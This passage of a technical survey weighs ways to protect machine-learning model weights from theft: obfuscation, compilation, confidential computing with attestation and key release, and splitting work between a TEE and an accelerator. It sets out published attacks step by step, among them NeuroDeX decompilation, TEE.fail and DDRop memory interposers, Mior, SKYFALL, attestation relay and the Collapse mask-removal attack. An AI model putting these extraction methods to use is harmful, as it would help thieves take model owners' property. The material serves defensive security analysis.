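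Added layers of this kind perform real computation, so the attack's test for dummy layers now misses almost all of them. DLModelExplorer correctly identified only 0.5% of the added layers, and the share of weights it extracted fell from 98.76% to 52.52%.

That is a large drop, but the test counts a weight as extracted only if it almost exactly matches the original, so the result does not show how much of a working model a thief would get. An attacker who collected every layer, including the added ones, and identified each operation correctly would have a network that computes the same function with scaled weights. The attack identified only 57.60% of the layer types correctly, so it would not have assembled such a network unaided. Zhou and colleagues did not test whether a more careful attacker could.

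Song and colleagues extended the idea by tying the scaling to a customer's key. Their scheme, KeyObf, stores only part of each correction in the model. The rest arrives in an encrypted credential, without which the model gives wrong answers. This works against someone who has stolen only the files, if there are enough secret numbers. In a test with ten secret numbers, an automatic search using 100 labelled images and 2,000 trial runs restored most of the model's accuracy in all three attempts. With 88 or more, no attempt succeeded. But the key did not protect a running copy, from which DLModelExplorer extracted 48.9% of the weights with or without the key.

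A related approach spoils a small number of important weights and keeps the corrections in a TEE, which takes it beyond software.

### Compiling the model

A compiler for neural networks, such as TVM or GLOW, removes the need for a standard model file. It simplifies the network, for instance by merging a filter and the ReLU after it into a single step. It then rearranges the weights to suit the processor's memory and generates machine code. The result has no layer names and is not in a model format that ready-made tools can open. The list of connections may survive only as the order in which functions call one another.

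The compiled program still contains the weights as constants, because it needs them to run. Each layer, or group of merged layers, usually becomes its own function, with regular loops over fixed-size arrays. Small details can also reveal what a layer does. For example, a layer that averages blocks of 13 by 13 values has to divide by 169, so its code may contain the number 0.00591716, which is 1/169.

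Decompilation uses such traces to rebuild the model. *NeuroDeX* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) combines a standard decompiler, which turns machine code into something like source code, with the language model GPT-4o. GPT-4o reads each function's code and suggests which kind of layer it implements. NeuroDeX then runs the program and records where each function reads and writes its data. If one function writes to the address that another reads from, their layers are connected. The same records show where the weights are stored.

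Li and colleagues tested NeuroDeX on 96 programs compiled from 12 common models, using different compilers, versions and levels of optimisation. It recognised 99.22% of layer types in programs compiled with TVM and 97.62% in those compiled with GLOW. After the researchers corrected the remaining errors, the models NeuroDeX rebuilt from the 88 programs without quantization agreed with the originals almost perfectly. Identifying the layers and their settings took between 41 seconds and about five minutes for the four models the researchers timed.

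Quantization offers almost no protection in a model file but more in a compiled program, because the compiler can merge the quantization scale with other multiplications. An attacker then recovers each layer's weights only up to an unknown factor. NeuroDeX estimated these factors by sending 5,000 images to the compiled program and training only the factors on its outputs. Across eight quantized programs, the rebuilt models' top prediction out of 1,000 categories matched the original's 72% of the time on average. The results varied widely, and one model matched only 26.4% of the time. Training all the weights from scratch on the same 5,000 images never got above 0.6%, so even imperfectly recovered weights helped the attacker a great deal.

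All 12 were fairly small models, mostly for image recognition, so the experiments provide no direct evidence about large language models. The researchers also didn't test programs obfuscated after compiling. But GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models read code much better, so attacks of this kind have probably become easier.

### Models without a model file

Some compiled models still keep a description of their layers that the program reads as it runs. *Model-less Is the Best Model* (Zhou, Grundy and colleagues, 2024) presents CustomDLCoder, a tool that removes this description. It traces a TensorFlow Lite model through the general engine that runs it to find the code each layer uses. It then copies that code, fills in the settings and weights, and joins the pieces into one C++ program that runs the layers in order. The developer ships that program without the model file or the general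 engine.

The resulting program is harder for an attacker to find when searching through thousands of apps. A scanner that looks for typical names and formats found all 11 test models in their original form. It also found all 11 after obfuscation with ModelObfuscator, because that tool keeps a recognisable model file, but it found none of the CustomDLCoder versions. The developer can also apply ordinary code obfuscators to the program, although an optimising compiler may later remove some of the obfuscation.

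Zhou and colleagues tested CustomDLCoder mainly against tools that open or search for model files, which fail when there is no file. But the weights are still in the program, and the loops still follow the structure of the layers. NeuroDeX appeared a year later, but its experiments covered only TVM and GLOW, so they do not show how well CustomDLCoder would resist a decompiler built for its output. CustomDLCoder also depends on the details of TensorFlow Lite. It does not support every model, and its developers expect to need to update it as the engine changes.

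### Costs

The first published tests of these tools, compared with the same models in unprotected TensorFlow Lite, gave the following averages:

| Tool | Running time | Memory in use | Size on the device |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelObfuscator | About 1% more | About 20% more | 3.2 to 59.8 MB more |
| DynaMO | 4% more on a workstation, 1% more on a phone | 28% more | Not reported |
| CustomDLCoder | 22% less on a workstation, 24% less on a phone | 69% less on a workstation, 36% less on a phone | 44% less |

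CustomDLCoder saves time and space because its program does not read a model file and leaves out the parts of the engine that the model does not need. The saving in size is large for very small models but smaller for large ones, because their weights take up most of the space either way. For GPT-2, an early language model, it cut memory use on the workstation from 418 MB to 95 MB.

Song and colleagues measured much larger slowdowns for the other two tools. They ran six image classifiers that took 209 milliseconds on average without protection. ModelObfuscator raised this average to 335 milliseconds and DynaMO to 388, increases of 61% and 86%. KeyObf raised it to 391 milliseconds, but its effect varied widely by model. It added about a fifth to MobileNetV2's running time and more than doubled ResNet56's. The earlier tests used different models and machines, and nobody has explained why the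 results differ so much. A developer should measure the slowdown on the actual product before relying on the 1% figure, particularly if the model has many small layers.

### Which attackers these measures stop

Encryption at rest stops someone who finds a backup or takes the storage out of a discarded device, but it only slows them down if the key is in the same storage.

Obfuscation and compilation are most useful against attackers who rely on ready-made tools. Someone who scans an app store for models to steal will probably move on when the converter fails, because the next app has no protection. Huang and colleagues consider theft "far from trivial" where developers use their own encryption and engines, because an attacker must study each product separately. The advantage shrinks once a protection scheme becomes popular, because one good attack tool then works on every product that uses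 the scheme. DLModelExplorer shows that this can happen quickly.

A privileged attacker willing to spend days on one product can usually get a working model. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the requirement that an obfuscated model must still compute the original function. Whatever the owner has hidden must be reassembled during a legitimate run, which an attacker who controls the machine can observe as often as necessary. Theoretical limits on obfuscating programs in general are consistent with this explanation.

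None of these measures affects an attacker who only sends inputs and records answers, since they are meant to leave the answers unchanged. For a detector such as SafetyCore, hiding the weights makes it harder to compute images that fool it, but an attacker can still find such images by trial and error or train a surrogate model. Research on devices offers owners little help with this. Tsiatsikas and colleagues found that about a third of the attack papers they reviewed concern fooling models, while none of the defence papers address it and half deal with theft.

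For the weld camera, the likely thief is a competitor that buys one and gives it to an engineer. Encryption alone would delay that engineer by perhaps an afternoon. Compiling the quantized model and obfuscating the resulting program might add up to a delay of several weeks, though no published test has measured the effect of doing both. That delay is worth having if the manufacturer releases a better model every few months, and the approach has little downside if the compiled version also runs faster.

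## Running the model inside protected hardware

Obfuscation and compilation only delay an attacker who can watch the model run. Confidential computing is supposed to prevent that observation. The model runs in a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor encrypts with a key that no other software receives. Intel's version is called TDX and AMD's is called SEV-SNP. Both should keep out even the hypervisor, the program that creates and controls virtual machines. NVIDIA's recent graphics chips have a confidential mode that extends the protection to the hardware where most of a large model's computation runs.

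### Delivering the model

Suppose a company licenses a model for reading X-rays to a hospital that does not let its scans leave the building. The hospital owns and runs the server, and the company wants it to use the model without ever getting a readable copy. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes how to arrange this. In the hospital's case, the steps would be:

1. The company builds a disk image with all the software the model needs and signs it. It encrypts the weights.
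2. The company stores the decryption key in a key-management service, together with a policy that lists the software, hardware and settings it accepts.
3. The hospital's administrators prepare the server, switch the graphics chips to confidential mode and start a virtual machine from the company's image.
4. The server measures each piece of software that the virtual machine loads as it starts.
5. A verifier sends the virtual machine a nonce, which is a random number for one-time use. The virtual machine returns signed evidence about the processor, the graphics chips and the loaded software, with the nonce included.
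6. The verifier checks the evidence against the policy. It rejects old evidence, unexpected firmware or software, disabled security features, revoked certificates and graphics chips in an unapproved state.
7. The key-management service confirms who is asking and what the verifier decided, then sends the key over an encrypted connection.
8. The virtual machine decrypts the weights inside protected memory and begins to answer requests.

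A measurement is a hash of the software. Systems of this kind usually combine the hashes in a chain. After loading each component, the machine computes

m_new = hash(m_old ‖ hash(component)),

where ‖ means joining two values end to end. Changing a single driver changes every later value in the chain, and nobody knows how to choose another component that would bring the old value back. The final number therefore identifies the whole sequence of software. The nonce prevents a different trick, in which the hospital records a good response, alters the software and sends the old response again.

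NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle* recommends that the image contain little more than the inference server, the attestation program, graphics libraries and start-up code, and that remote login be disabled. According to NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary*, any component that handles unencrypted weights, prompts, answers or intermediate results must run inside the boundary. A bug in one of those components is dangerous because the hospital sends the inference server requests all day. If a malformed request could make the server return part of its memory, the hospital could read weights even though every attestation check passed. NVIDIA lists vulnerable inference code among the risks that confidential computing does not protect against.

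NVIDIA's procedure puts the key-management service on the customer's premises, so the model can restart when the internet connection is down. But the customer's staff may then administer the service that holds the key. A company that distrusts its customer should run the service itself and accept that the model cannot start without a connection.

Sources differ on whether the weights are encrypted in the graphics chip's memory. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) describe them as encrypted there, in the processor's memory, and on the links between chips. Jain and colleagues say the graphics chips only restrict access to their memory. If they are right, someone who could probe that memory directly would find the weights unencrypted. This would take laboratory skills, because the memory sits inside the same package as the chip.

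### What each party can still see

The arrangement divides knowledge among several parties, though one organisation may have more than one role. The hospital, for example, is both the customer and the machine's operator.

| Party | Can see | Should not be able to see |
|---|---|---|
| Model owner | The image, the weights and the release policy | Prompts, answers and the customer's logs |
| Customer | Prompts, answers and any logs it keeps | Weights and keys |
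| Machine operator | Processor, memory and network use, chip health, firmware state, speed and errors | Weights, keys, prompts and answers |
| Key-release administrator | Attestation results and release decisions | The inside of the virtual machine |

NVIDIA's *Operations and Failure Handling* advises keeping even confidential model names out of the attestation logs. Under its guidance, administrators may restart or replace the virtual machine in an emergency, but they do not get a login or an unencrypted key. If an emergency repair changes any measured component, the service stops releasing keys until someone has reviewed and approved the new measurement. A hospital that replaces a faulty driver on a Saturday night could therefore lose access to the model until the company's staff respond, so the two should agree in advance who approves new measurements and how quickly.

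The hospital could still train a surrogate model on the answers, and the model owner cannot watch for this because it gives up access to the prompts. Any limit on queries would have to run inside the image.

### What the protection costs

Asad and Grunseid, who work at the company Confidential.ai, measured the cost on one server with eight NVIDIA B200 chips, which belong to the Blackwell generation. They ran each workload with and without confidential computing on the same machine and found these losses of speed:

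| Workload | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| One chip, tuned software | Under 1% |
| Four chips, 229-billion-parameter model, long answers | About 1.5% |
| Eight chips, same model and answers | About 3% |
| Stock software, or work the setup does not suit | 30 to 40% |
| Training on eight chips | 10 to 13% |

Confidential mode hardly slows calculations, but it delays data and commands that cross between chips. The processor controls the graphics chip by sending it commands, and confidential mode encrypts them, which raises the time for each command from 3.45 to 15.7 microseconds. In one test, a language model with nine billion parameters needed about 185 commands for each step of its answer, which adds 185 × 12.25 microseconds, or about 2.3 milliseconds, per step. The measured step time grew by that amount, from 4.5 to 6.8 milliseconds, and the server produced a third fewer tokens per second.

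Software can avoid most of these commands by recording a whole step in advance as a "CUDA graph", which the chip replays after a single command. In a synthetic test, this reduced the time added by confidential mode from 141% to 4%. Confidential mode also slows serving software when it copies each token back to the processor. Normally the graphics chip works on the next token during the copy, but in confidential mode it waits for the copy to finish. With SGLang, a widely used engine, this reduced throughput by 34 to 39%. Asad and Grunseid moved the copying to a separate thread, which cut the loss to nearly zero on another model.

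Encrypting traffic between graphics chips causes a performance loss that tuning cannot remove. The loss is larger when exchanging data makes up more of the work. For the 229-billion-parameter model on eight chips, it was 14.4% when answers were 256 tokens long but only 1.1% at 2,048 tokens, because most of the exchange happens while the model reads the prompt. Training loses more because the chips exchange data constantly. The 10 to 13% figure applies to training with 16-bit numbers, and a run with 8-bit numbers took 24% longer.

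Confidential mode also makes the model slower to load. Asad and Grunseid measured transfers to the graphics chip at 3.5 gigabytes per second with it and 51.6 without it. At those rates, a 200-gigabyte model takes about a minute to load instead of four seconds, which hardly matters for a server that runs for weeks.

Other measurements broadly agree about inference. NVIDIA found minimal performance losses with optimised software on its newer Blackwell Ultra chips. Tinfoil (2026), which sells confidential AI services, measured delays between tokens that were about 1% longer with a tuned engine and about 30% longer with an untuned one. The increase exceeded 100% when the server handled few requests at once. For training, Tinfoil measured an overhead of 18 to 32%, clearly worse than Asad and Grunseid's result, but the two teams used different training software. On the older H100 chip, *Benchmarking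 Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports delays 21 to 30% longer.

NVIDIA, in *Confidential AI Solutions*, advertises that customers can move any model into protected hardware without code changes. They can, but a customer that does this with stock software may lose 35% of throughput rather than 3%. It would then need about 54% more graphics chips to serve the same number of users. Tinfoil's result for lightly loaded servers is particularly relevant to a small hospital with few simultaneous users. Tuning seems to help under light loads too, since Asad and Grunseid found no loss with one to eight simultaneous requests.

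Asad and Grunseid did not test whether the protection works. Other researchers have, and since October 2025 they have broken it in several ways.

### Encryption that repeats itself

A processor in confidential mode encrypts data on its way to the memory modules and decrypts it on the way back. Server processors from Intel and AMD do this deterministically, so writing the same value to the same address with the same key always produces the same encrypted value. Someone who records the traffic cannot simply decrypt it, but can see when a value repeats at the same address. If a program stores a yes-or-no answer at one address, the observer sees only two encrypted values there and can tell when the answer changes.

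In the TEE.fail attack, disclosed in October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) used repetitions in encrypted memory traffic to recover secret keys. They recorded the traffic with an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, but they built theirs for under $1,000 from second-hand parts, with tweezers and a simple soldering iron. The attacker needs physical access to the server and control of its operating system.

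On an Intel server whose security status was fully up to date, researchers extracted the key used to authenticate the machine's attestation statements. Intel certifies such a key for each machine, and a remote verifier accepts whatever the key has signed. With a stolen key, an attacker can sign a statement that any software is running in a protected virtual machine, even if it has no protection at all. The attacker can do this from a different computer, because the signature depends only on the key.

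For a model owner, having a server's key extracted is worse than losing the contents of one protected machine. An attacker could buy a server, extract its key at home and use it to request models meant for protected servers elsewhere. If the owner's policy accepts any genuine Intel machine, the key-management service will send the attacker the model key.

Chuang and colleagues passed NVIDIA's attestation check while running the workload without protection. They presented genuine evidence from a graphics chip in another computer as if it came from their own, and did not need to steal NVIDIA's signing key. The verifier relies on the processor's statement to show that trustworthy software is collecting the graphics chip's evidence, so it loses that assurance if the statement is forged.

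AMD's newest server processors have a feature called ciphertext hiding, which prevents the hypervisor from reading encrypted memory but does not hide memory traffic from an interposer. Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from a program inside a confidential virtual machine on one of these processors as well.

Intel's earlier design for personal computers was stronger because it did not use deterministic encryption, but its protected regions could hold only 512 megabytes. Intel weakened the encryption so that servers could protect up to a terabyte. Large models need that capacity, and so far nobody has combined it with the earlier design's guarantees at an acceptable cost.

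### Old data that still looks valid

Server memory encryption also lacks freshness, meaning that the processor cannot check whether the data it reads is the latest version. Suppose a program writes 5 to an address and later replaces it with 8. If the second write never reaches the memory module, the processor will read the old encrypted value, decrypt it correctly to 5 and continue. To detect this, it would have to keep some record of versions for the whole memory, which takes space and time.

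In *DDRop*, published in September 2026, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues exploit this with an interposer that makes chosen writes disappear without the processor detecting it. The parts cost $159 per device when they made ten, excluding labour and design research. The attacker needs one short visit to install the device, along with control of the hypervisor and the BIOS, the firmware that starts the server. The attacker can do the rest through software. Unlike the TEE.fail equipment, the device runs at the memory's normal speed, so it is harder to notice.

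On Intel's TDX, De Meulemeester and colleagues used stale data to gain control of the tables that decide which memory a virtual machine may use. They then got two results that matter to a model owner:

- They switched another party's running virtual machine into debug mode and read its memory. Each attempt had a 50% chance of success, and the machine's attestation status did not change afterwards. In the X-ray example, the hospital could read the model key or the decrypted weights if they were in the processor's memory at the time.
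- They started a virtual machine of their own and replaced its recorded measurement with that of a trusted one. The processor then signed a report that described the trusted software, although the attacker's software was running.

TDX has a stronger optional mode with cryptographic integrity checks, which would prevent the attack on another party's machine but not the forged measurement. That is a serious gap, because an attacker with a forged measurement can request the model key directly, without breaking into the company's virtual machine. Revoking stolen signing keys would not help either, because the attacker has not stolen any and a genuine processor signs the report.

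De Meulemeester and colleagues also interfered with protected virtual machines on AMD's SEV-SNP, but the forged reports they describe are for TDX. They published the circuit diagrams, board files and firmware for their device. A competent engineer can copy it without repeating the research, though using it to attack a particular model would still take work.

### Attacks without special equipment

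In November 2026, researchers disclosed two ways to attack AMD processors without using an interposer (The Hacker News, *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets*, 2026).

The Mior attack requires control of the hypervisor and the BIOS, plus an attached device such as a graphics card, which an AI server already has. SEV-SNP keeps a table that records who owns each page of memory and what they may do with it. A security processor on the chip fills in the table when the server starts. The Mior team, from ETH Zurich, diverted some of the entries to a graphics card they controlled. The server started without errors, but part of the real table remained blank, including the entry that protects the table itself.

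The team could then read and change a confidential virtual machine's memory, and this worked in all 1,000 attempts. The team also gave a malicious virtual machine the measurement of a harmless one, so the attestation report described the wrong software. Ciphertext hiding did not protect against the attack. The team tested one AMD Zen 5 processor and thinks Zen 3 and Zen 4 processors may also be affected.

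Mior corrupts the routing of data inside the server, according to the attack's web page, *Mior* (2026). The host can change this routing, but the security processor relies on its data going to the right place. Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026), in *FABRICKED*, had already diverted the same internal traffic to read protected memory and forge attestation reports. Mior uses a separate flaw, which AMD's fix for the earlier attack did not address. In January 2026, *StackWarp* (2026) had also broken SEV-SNP, through the part of the processor that manages a program's stack.

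The SKYFALL attack, from researchers at ETH Zurich and Google, requires only control of the hypervisor. It exploits data that remains in the processor's cache, a small, fast store for recently used values. According to *SKYFALL*, the processor uses a short code based on an address to predict where in the cache to look. Two addresses can share a code, so a request for permitted data can briefly expose forbidden data.

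The researchers recovered a disk-encryption key from a test virtual machine this way. They made the test easier by altering the virtual machine's software to pause while the key was in the processor's registers. According to The Hacker News, they believe a real attacker could get the same effect with a known technique for running a virtual machine one step at a time. The encrypted weights are already on the customer's disk, so an attacker who wants the model only needs to leak the key through the cache, and the key may be only 32 bytes long, compared with hundreds of gigabytes for the weights.

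Neither AMD nor Intel has a clear advantage for a server in the hands of an untrusted customer. The software attacks above all concern AMD, but the attestation key stolen in TEE.fail and the measurements forged in DDRop both came from Intel processors.

### A verified connection to the wrong machine

Attestation can also fail even when the hardware works correctly. The verifier must confirm that it is connected to a particular protected machine, but the evidence mainly identifies the machine's software. Many systems try to fix this with attested TLS, which adds attestation evidence to TLS, the usual protocol for encrypted internet connections.

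SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden. The researchers examined seven ways of tying attestation evidence to the connection, and none prevented a relay attack, in which the client checks evidence from a genuine protected server but encrypts its data for a malicious one. The attacker needs a compromised machine and a way to redirect the connection to it. Affected products include Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp and Edgeless Systems' confidential-computing product, Contrast.

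The reported cases involve users who send private data to a server, but in model delivery the owner's key-management service sends the secret, which is the model key. If the service relies on attested TLS alone, a relay could deliver the key to an unprotected machine. The hospital would be well placed to try this because it controls the network around the server.

The owner can reduce the risk by recording the identity of each approved machine in advance and checking it before releasing a key. NVIDIA's procedure checks the identity of whoever requests the key, but this would not be enough if the identity were just a name or password that an administrator could copy to another machine.

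### Which flaws an update can fix

| Attack | Access needed | Equipment | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail | Physical access and control of the operating system | Under $1,000 | No update for current Intel processors |
| DDRop | One short physical visit, then control of the hypervisor and BIOS | $159 in parts | No known way to add freshness to current processors |
| Mior | Control of the hypervisor and BIOS | A graphics card or similar device | AMD firmware |
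| SKYFALL | Control of the hypervisor | None | AMD microcode |
| Relay | A compromised machine and a way to redirect the connection | None | A better protocol and checks on machine identity |

AMD can repair Mior and SKYFALL because both depend on errors in how the processor starts up and cleans up. It lists fixes for both dated 12 August 2026, but server makers must include them in their own BIOS updates. AMD planned to send server makers the necessary firmware in November for SKYFALL and in December for Mior, so many servers probably remain exposed at the end of 2026.

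In a customer's data centre, the customer may be the one who installs the firmware update, and a customer that wants to copy the model has a reason to delay it. The model's owner can change the release policy so that servers with old firmware no longer receive a key. This does not recover anything that has already leaked, and it forces honest customers to update on the owner's schedule, possibly with some downtime.

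The interposer attacks are harder to fix because they exploit the way the memory encryption works. Chuang and colleagues report that, according to Intel, a microcode update cannot change the encryption engine in current processors. An update therefore cannot make the encryption less repetitive, and probably cannot add freshness either. Firmware might block some of the routes DDRop used, but the processor would still accept old data as current.

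The relay weakness falls between these cases. Developers can change a protocol in software, and a working group at the IETF, which sets internet standards, is using formal verification (mathematical checking of a protocol's design) in its work on attested connections. But an owner has no finished fix to install, because none of the seven methods in the study worked.

Even a fully updated server may not stay secure for long. Researchers published at least three software attacks on the integrity of SEV-SNP in 2026, including Mior. The owner of a valuable model should assume more will follow and be able to withdraw approval from a processor type within hours.

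### When the attacker owns the server

The chip makers consider the interposer attacks outside what their products are meant to protect against. AMD says in its response to TEE.fail, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), that it plans no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. Intel, in *TEE.fail* (2025), refers to an earlier statement that such attacks are out of scope and leaves it unchanged. NVIDIA also excludes physical attacks.

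The security writer Bruce Schneier rejects this defence in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), arguing that physical access is exactly the threat these protected regions are supposed to guard against. De Meulemeester and colleagues argue similarly that confidential computing is meant to protect against the cloud provider, yet a provider's technicians can reach the servers, someone could tamper with a machine during delivery, and the authorities could compel a provider to give them access.

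The vendors' position makes some sense for a large cloud company. Its data centres have guards, cameras and locked racks, and the people who can open a server are often not the people who administer its software. TEE.fail and DDRop require both physical access and control of the host, so confidential computing there provides real protection against a remote intruder or a single dishonest administrator. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, takes a similar view in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025). It notes that the technology has vulnerabilities and lacks security certifications, but considers it a significant additional layer of defence.

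The argument fails when the customer owns the machine. Intel and AMD leave physical security to whoever operates the server. In the X-ray example, that is the hospital, the party the company wants to keep out. The hospital can install an interposer whenever it likes and already has the administrator's password. A successful attestation shows which software is running only if the company can assume that the hospital has not tampered with the hardware.

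Chuang and colleagues describe two countermeasures that some operators of protected systems are adopting. One is a check that the server is in a secure data centre. The other is an allow-list of individual processors, which prevents a machine outside the list from obtaining secrets even with a valid attestation. Both work well against someone who extracts a signing key at home. For the hospital, a location check can only confirm that the server is in the hospital. The allow-list stops outsiders from posing as the hospital, but it must include the hospital's own processor.

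The company's model is better protected if the hospital provides only the room and the power while another firm administers the server, as in Amazon's arrangement for Claude. The hospital then has physical access but not the software control that TEE.fail and DDRop also require. The hospital might still gain that control by tampering with the machine, so this separation makes an attack harder but not impossible. A contract can also allow inspections and forbid the hospital from opening the server.

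Most hospitals have little use for a stolen X-ray model and a lot to lose if caught copying it, so the company can reasonably ship to them under confidential computing, with an allow-list and a policy that requires current firmware. It should be more careful with an unfamiliar reseller that insists on keeping the server in its own building and administering it alone, because such a buyer may need only a few hundred dollars of equipment to copy the model.

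## Splitting a model between protected hardware and an ordinary accelerator

Few phones or cameras have a graphics chip with a confidential mode. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*, note that mature support hardly exists outside NVIDIA's recent server chips. But many phones have a TEE in the main processor, such as Arm's TrustZone, alongside an ordinary accelerator whose memory a privileged attacker can read. Several designs split a model between the two, with the secrets stored in the TEE and most of the arithmetic done on the accelerator.

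### Why the whole model rarely fits

Small models can run entirely inside TrustZone. In *Protecting CPU AI On Edge TEEs*, Vandenberghe, Gunn and colleagues (2026) ran unmodified vision models in TrustZone on an NVIDIA Jetson board to recognise handwritten digits and everyday objects, and they report about 6% more delay per answer. They used OP-TEE, an open-source operating system for TrustZone that does not let a program start a second thread, so a model cannot spread its work over several processor cores. Models also have little memory available.

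A language model can need far more memory than a trusted execution environment (TEE) provides. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model by current standards, has 1.54 billion weights and takes up about 3 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. *Phantom* (Bai, Chowdhuryy and colleagues, 2025) reports that Intel's first TEEs for personal computers gave programs less than 128 megabytes of usable memory. This obstacle can be overcome in some cases, and TZ-LLM uses TrustZone to protect language models on phones. But most researchers have tried to keep the TEE's share of the work small.

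### Masking the input or the weights

DarkneTZ, an early design, runs selected layers of a model in TrustZone and the rest outside it. This makes it harder for an attacker to learn whether a particular record was in the training data, but the attacker can still read all the weights in the layers outside TrustZone.

Slalom, by Tramèr and Boneh, divides the work by type of operation. The graphics chip multiplies matrices, which is most of the work, and the TEE does the rest. *From Models to Services* (2026) outlines how Slalom hides the customer's input from the chip. Suppose a layer multiplies its input by 4 and the input is 3. The TEE adds a random 10 and sends 13. The chip returns 52, and the TEE subtracts 4 × 10 = 40, which it computed in advance, to get 12. The TEE also checks the chip's results with Freivalds' algorithm, a random test that takes much less work than repeating the multiplication.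 But the chip needs the weight, 4, to do the multiplication, so Slalom does not protect the model's weights.

Later designs mask the weights instead. Let X be a layer's input and W its weights. The TEE gives the accelerator a masked matrix W̃, the accelerator returns XW̃, and the TEE removes the effect of the mask to get XW.

The safest mask would add an independent random number to every weight, so that W̃ = W + R. The TEE would then have to compute XR and subtract it. Computing XR takes as much work as computing XW, and the TEE cannot do it in advance because X changes with every request. Practical masks therefore need a structure that lets the TEE remove them with little computation.

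### Four cheap masks

In September 2026, researchers at Tsinghua University showed that seven published designs rely on only four kinds of mask. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, describe them as follows:

| Mask | What the accelerator receives | How the TEE recovers XW | Used in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse: change a few weights | W + S | Subtract XS | NNSplitter, Magnitude |
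| Low-rank: shift all columns along a few shared directions | W + ABᵀ | Subtract (XA)Bᵀ | LoRO, ArrowCloak |
| Permutation: reorder the columns | WΠ | Restore the order | TransLinkGuard, ArrowCloak |
| Scaling: multiply each column by its own factor | WD | Divide by the factors | Soter, TSQP, ArrowCloak |

TransLinkGuard shuffles the weights of neighbouring layers into different orders. The trusted execution environment (TEE) has to rearrange one layer's output before the next layer can use it, so a copy without the TEE produces nonsense. NNSplitter changes only about 0.002% of the weights and keeps their original values in the TEE.

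BERT-Base, an early language model from Google, has layers of 768 by 768 weights. Multiplying one token's 768 numbers by such a layer takes 768 × 768 = 589,824 multiplications. In a rank-2 mask ABᵀ, A and B each have 768 rows and two columns. In the TEE, computing XA takes 1,536 multiplications and gives two numbers, and multiplying those by Bᵀ takes another 1,536. The total of 3,072 is about 0.5% of the number needed for the full layer.

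The rank-2 mask takes little computation because it covers so few dimensions. Each column of W is a vector in 768-dimensional space. The mask shifts every column by a different amount, but always within the same two-dimensional subspace, leaving the other 766 dimensions unmasked.

A three-dimensional example with one masked direction shows the weakness. The mask adds 70 to the first number of the column (3, 1, 2) and −20 to the first number of (4, 0, 5), so the accelerator receives (73, 1, 2) and (−16, 0, 5). An attacker who knows that the mask changes only the first number can ignore that number and read (1, 2) and (0, 5). Real masks use directions that are not aligned with the coordinate axes, so the attacker has to find them first.

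The other masks have similar weaknesses. A sparse mask leaves almost every number unchanged, and permutation and scaling preserve the columns' directions, as they do in obfuscation without a TEE. Fine-tuning usually changes a column's direction only slightly, so an attacker can again match the masked columns with those of the public base model.

### Two theorems about stacking

An owner might use several masks at once to cover any gaps in each one. Zhou and colleagues proved two theorems about this approach.

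The first theorem is that a stack of masks still gives exact answers, that its overhead is the sum of the masks' overheads, and that it is no easier to break than any mask in it. To see why the last part holds, suppose an attacker has a tool that breaks permutation combined with scaling. The attacker could then break a model that uses only permutation by scaling its columns at random and applying the tool. The proof requires that an attacker who sees one mask can simulate everything the full stack would reveal. The stack may still be no stronger than its strongest mask.

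According to the second theorem, every affordable stack of these masks, in any order and with any repetitions, reduces to

W̃ = (W + S + L)DΠ,

with one sparse mask S, one low-rank mask L = ABᵀ, one scaling D and one permutation Π. For example, suppose the TEE multiplies two columns by 2 and 5, swaps them, and then multiplies the new first column by 3 and the new second one by 4. It could have got the same result by multiplying the original columns by 8 and 15 and then swapping them. Two low-rank masks of ranks 2 and 3 also combine into one of rank 5 at most.

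Even if an owner applies twenty masks, the attacker therefore faces at most four, and a single attack that defeats this form works against every such stack.

### Collapse

Zhou and colleagues built that attack and named it Collapse. The attacker owns the device, runs the model normally and records everything that passes between the TEE and the accelerator. The attacker also knows the public base model and can query the protected model to label a set of examples up to 1% of the size of the original training set. The attack does not break the TEE, so an owner has to consider physical attacks on the TEE separately.

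Many designs change their masks regularly, which gives the attacker several differently masked copies of the same weights. In the tests of the full stack, the sparse mask stayed the same and the other three changed. The attack has three stages:

1. **Align the copies.** The attacker takes 32 columns from each of two copies and counts the independent directions among all 64. If both sets come from the same original columns and the low-rank masks have rank 2, there are 36: 32 from the weights and two from each mask. Each mismatched column adds one. The attacker swaps columns until the count falls to 36, then uses the same test to pair them individually.
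2. **Remove the low-rank mask.** Two separate blocks of columns contain different weights but the same mask directions, so whatever the blocks have in common belongs to the mask. The attacker does this for two pairs of copies. Each pair exposes the dimensions that the other pair's masks cover, which lets the attacker calculate the mask and subtract it.
3. **Restore the model.** The attacker matches the columns with the public base model to find their original order and approximate length. Where a weight looks out of place, the attacker substitutes the public value. Fine-tuning on the labelled examples then corrects much of the remaining error.

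For BERT-Base on one language task, the first stage aligned every column. The second recovered the low-rank mask with 99.97% similarity, and the third found about 99% of the weights that the sparse mask had changed.

The researchers tested four models with between 86 million and 1.54 billion weights, on one image task and three language tasks. The average accuracy of the attacker's surrogate model over ten combinations of model and task was:

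| What the attacker starts from | Surrogate's average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unprotected weights | 91.1% |
| One kind of mask (NNSplitter, LoRO, TSQP or TransLinkGuard) | 90.5 to 90.6% |
| Three kinds of mask (ArrowCloak) | 90.3% |
| All four kinds | 90.0% |
| The public base model alone | 62.5% |

Access to the unprotected weights gives the attacker a gain of 28.6 percentage points. The full stack removed 1.1 of those points, or about 4% of the gain. Zhou and colleagues ran each test only once, so the small differences between the masks may be noise.

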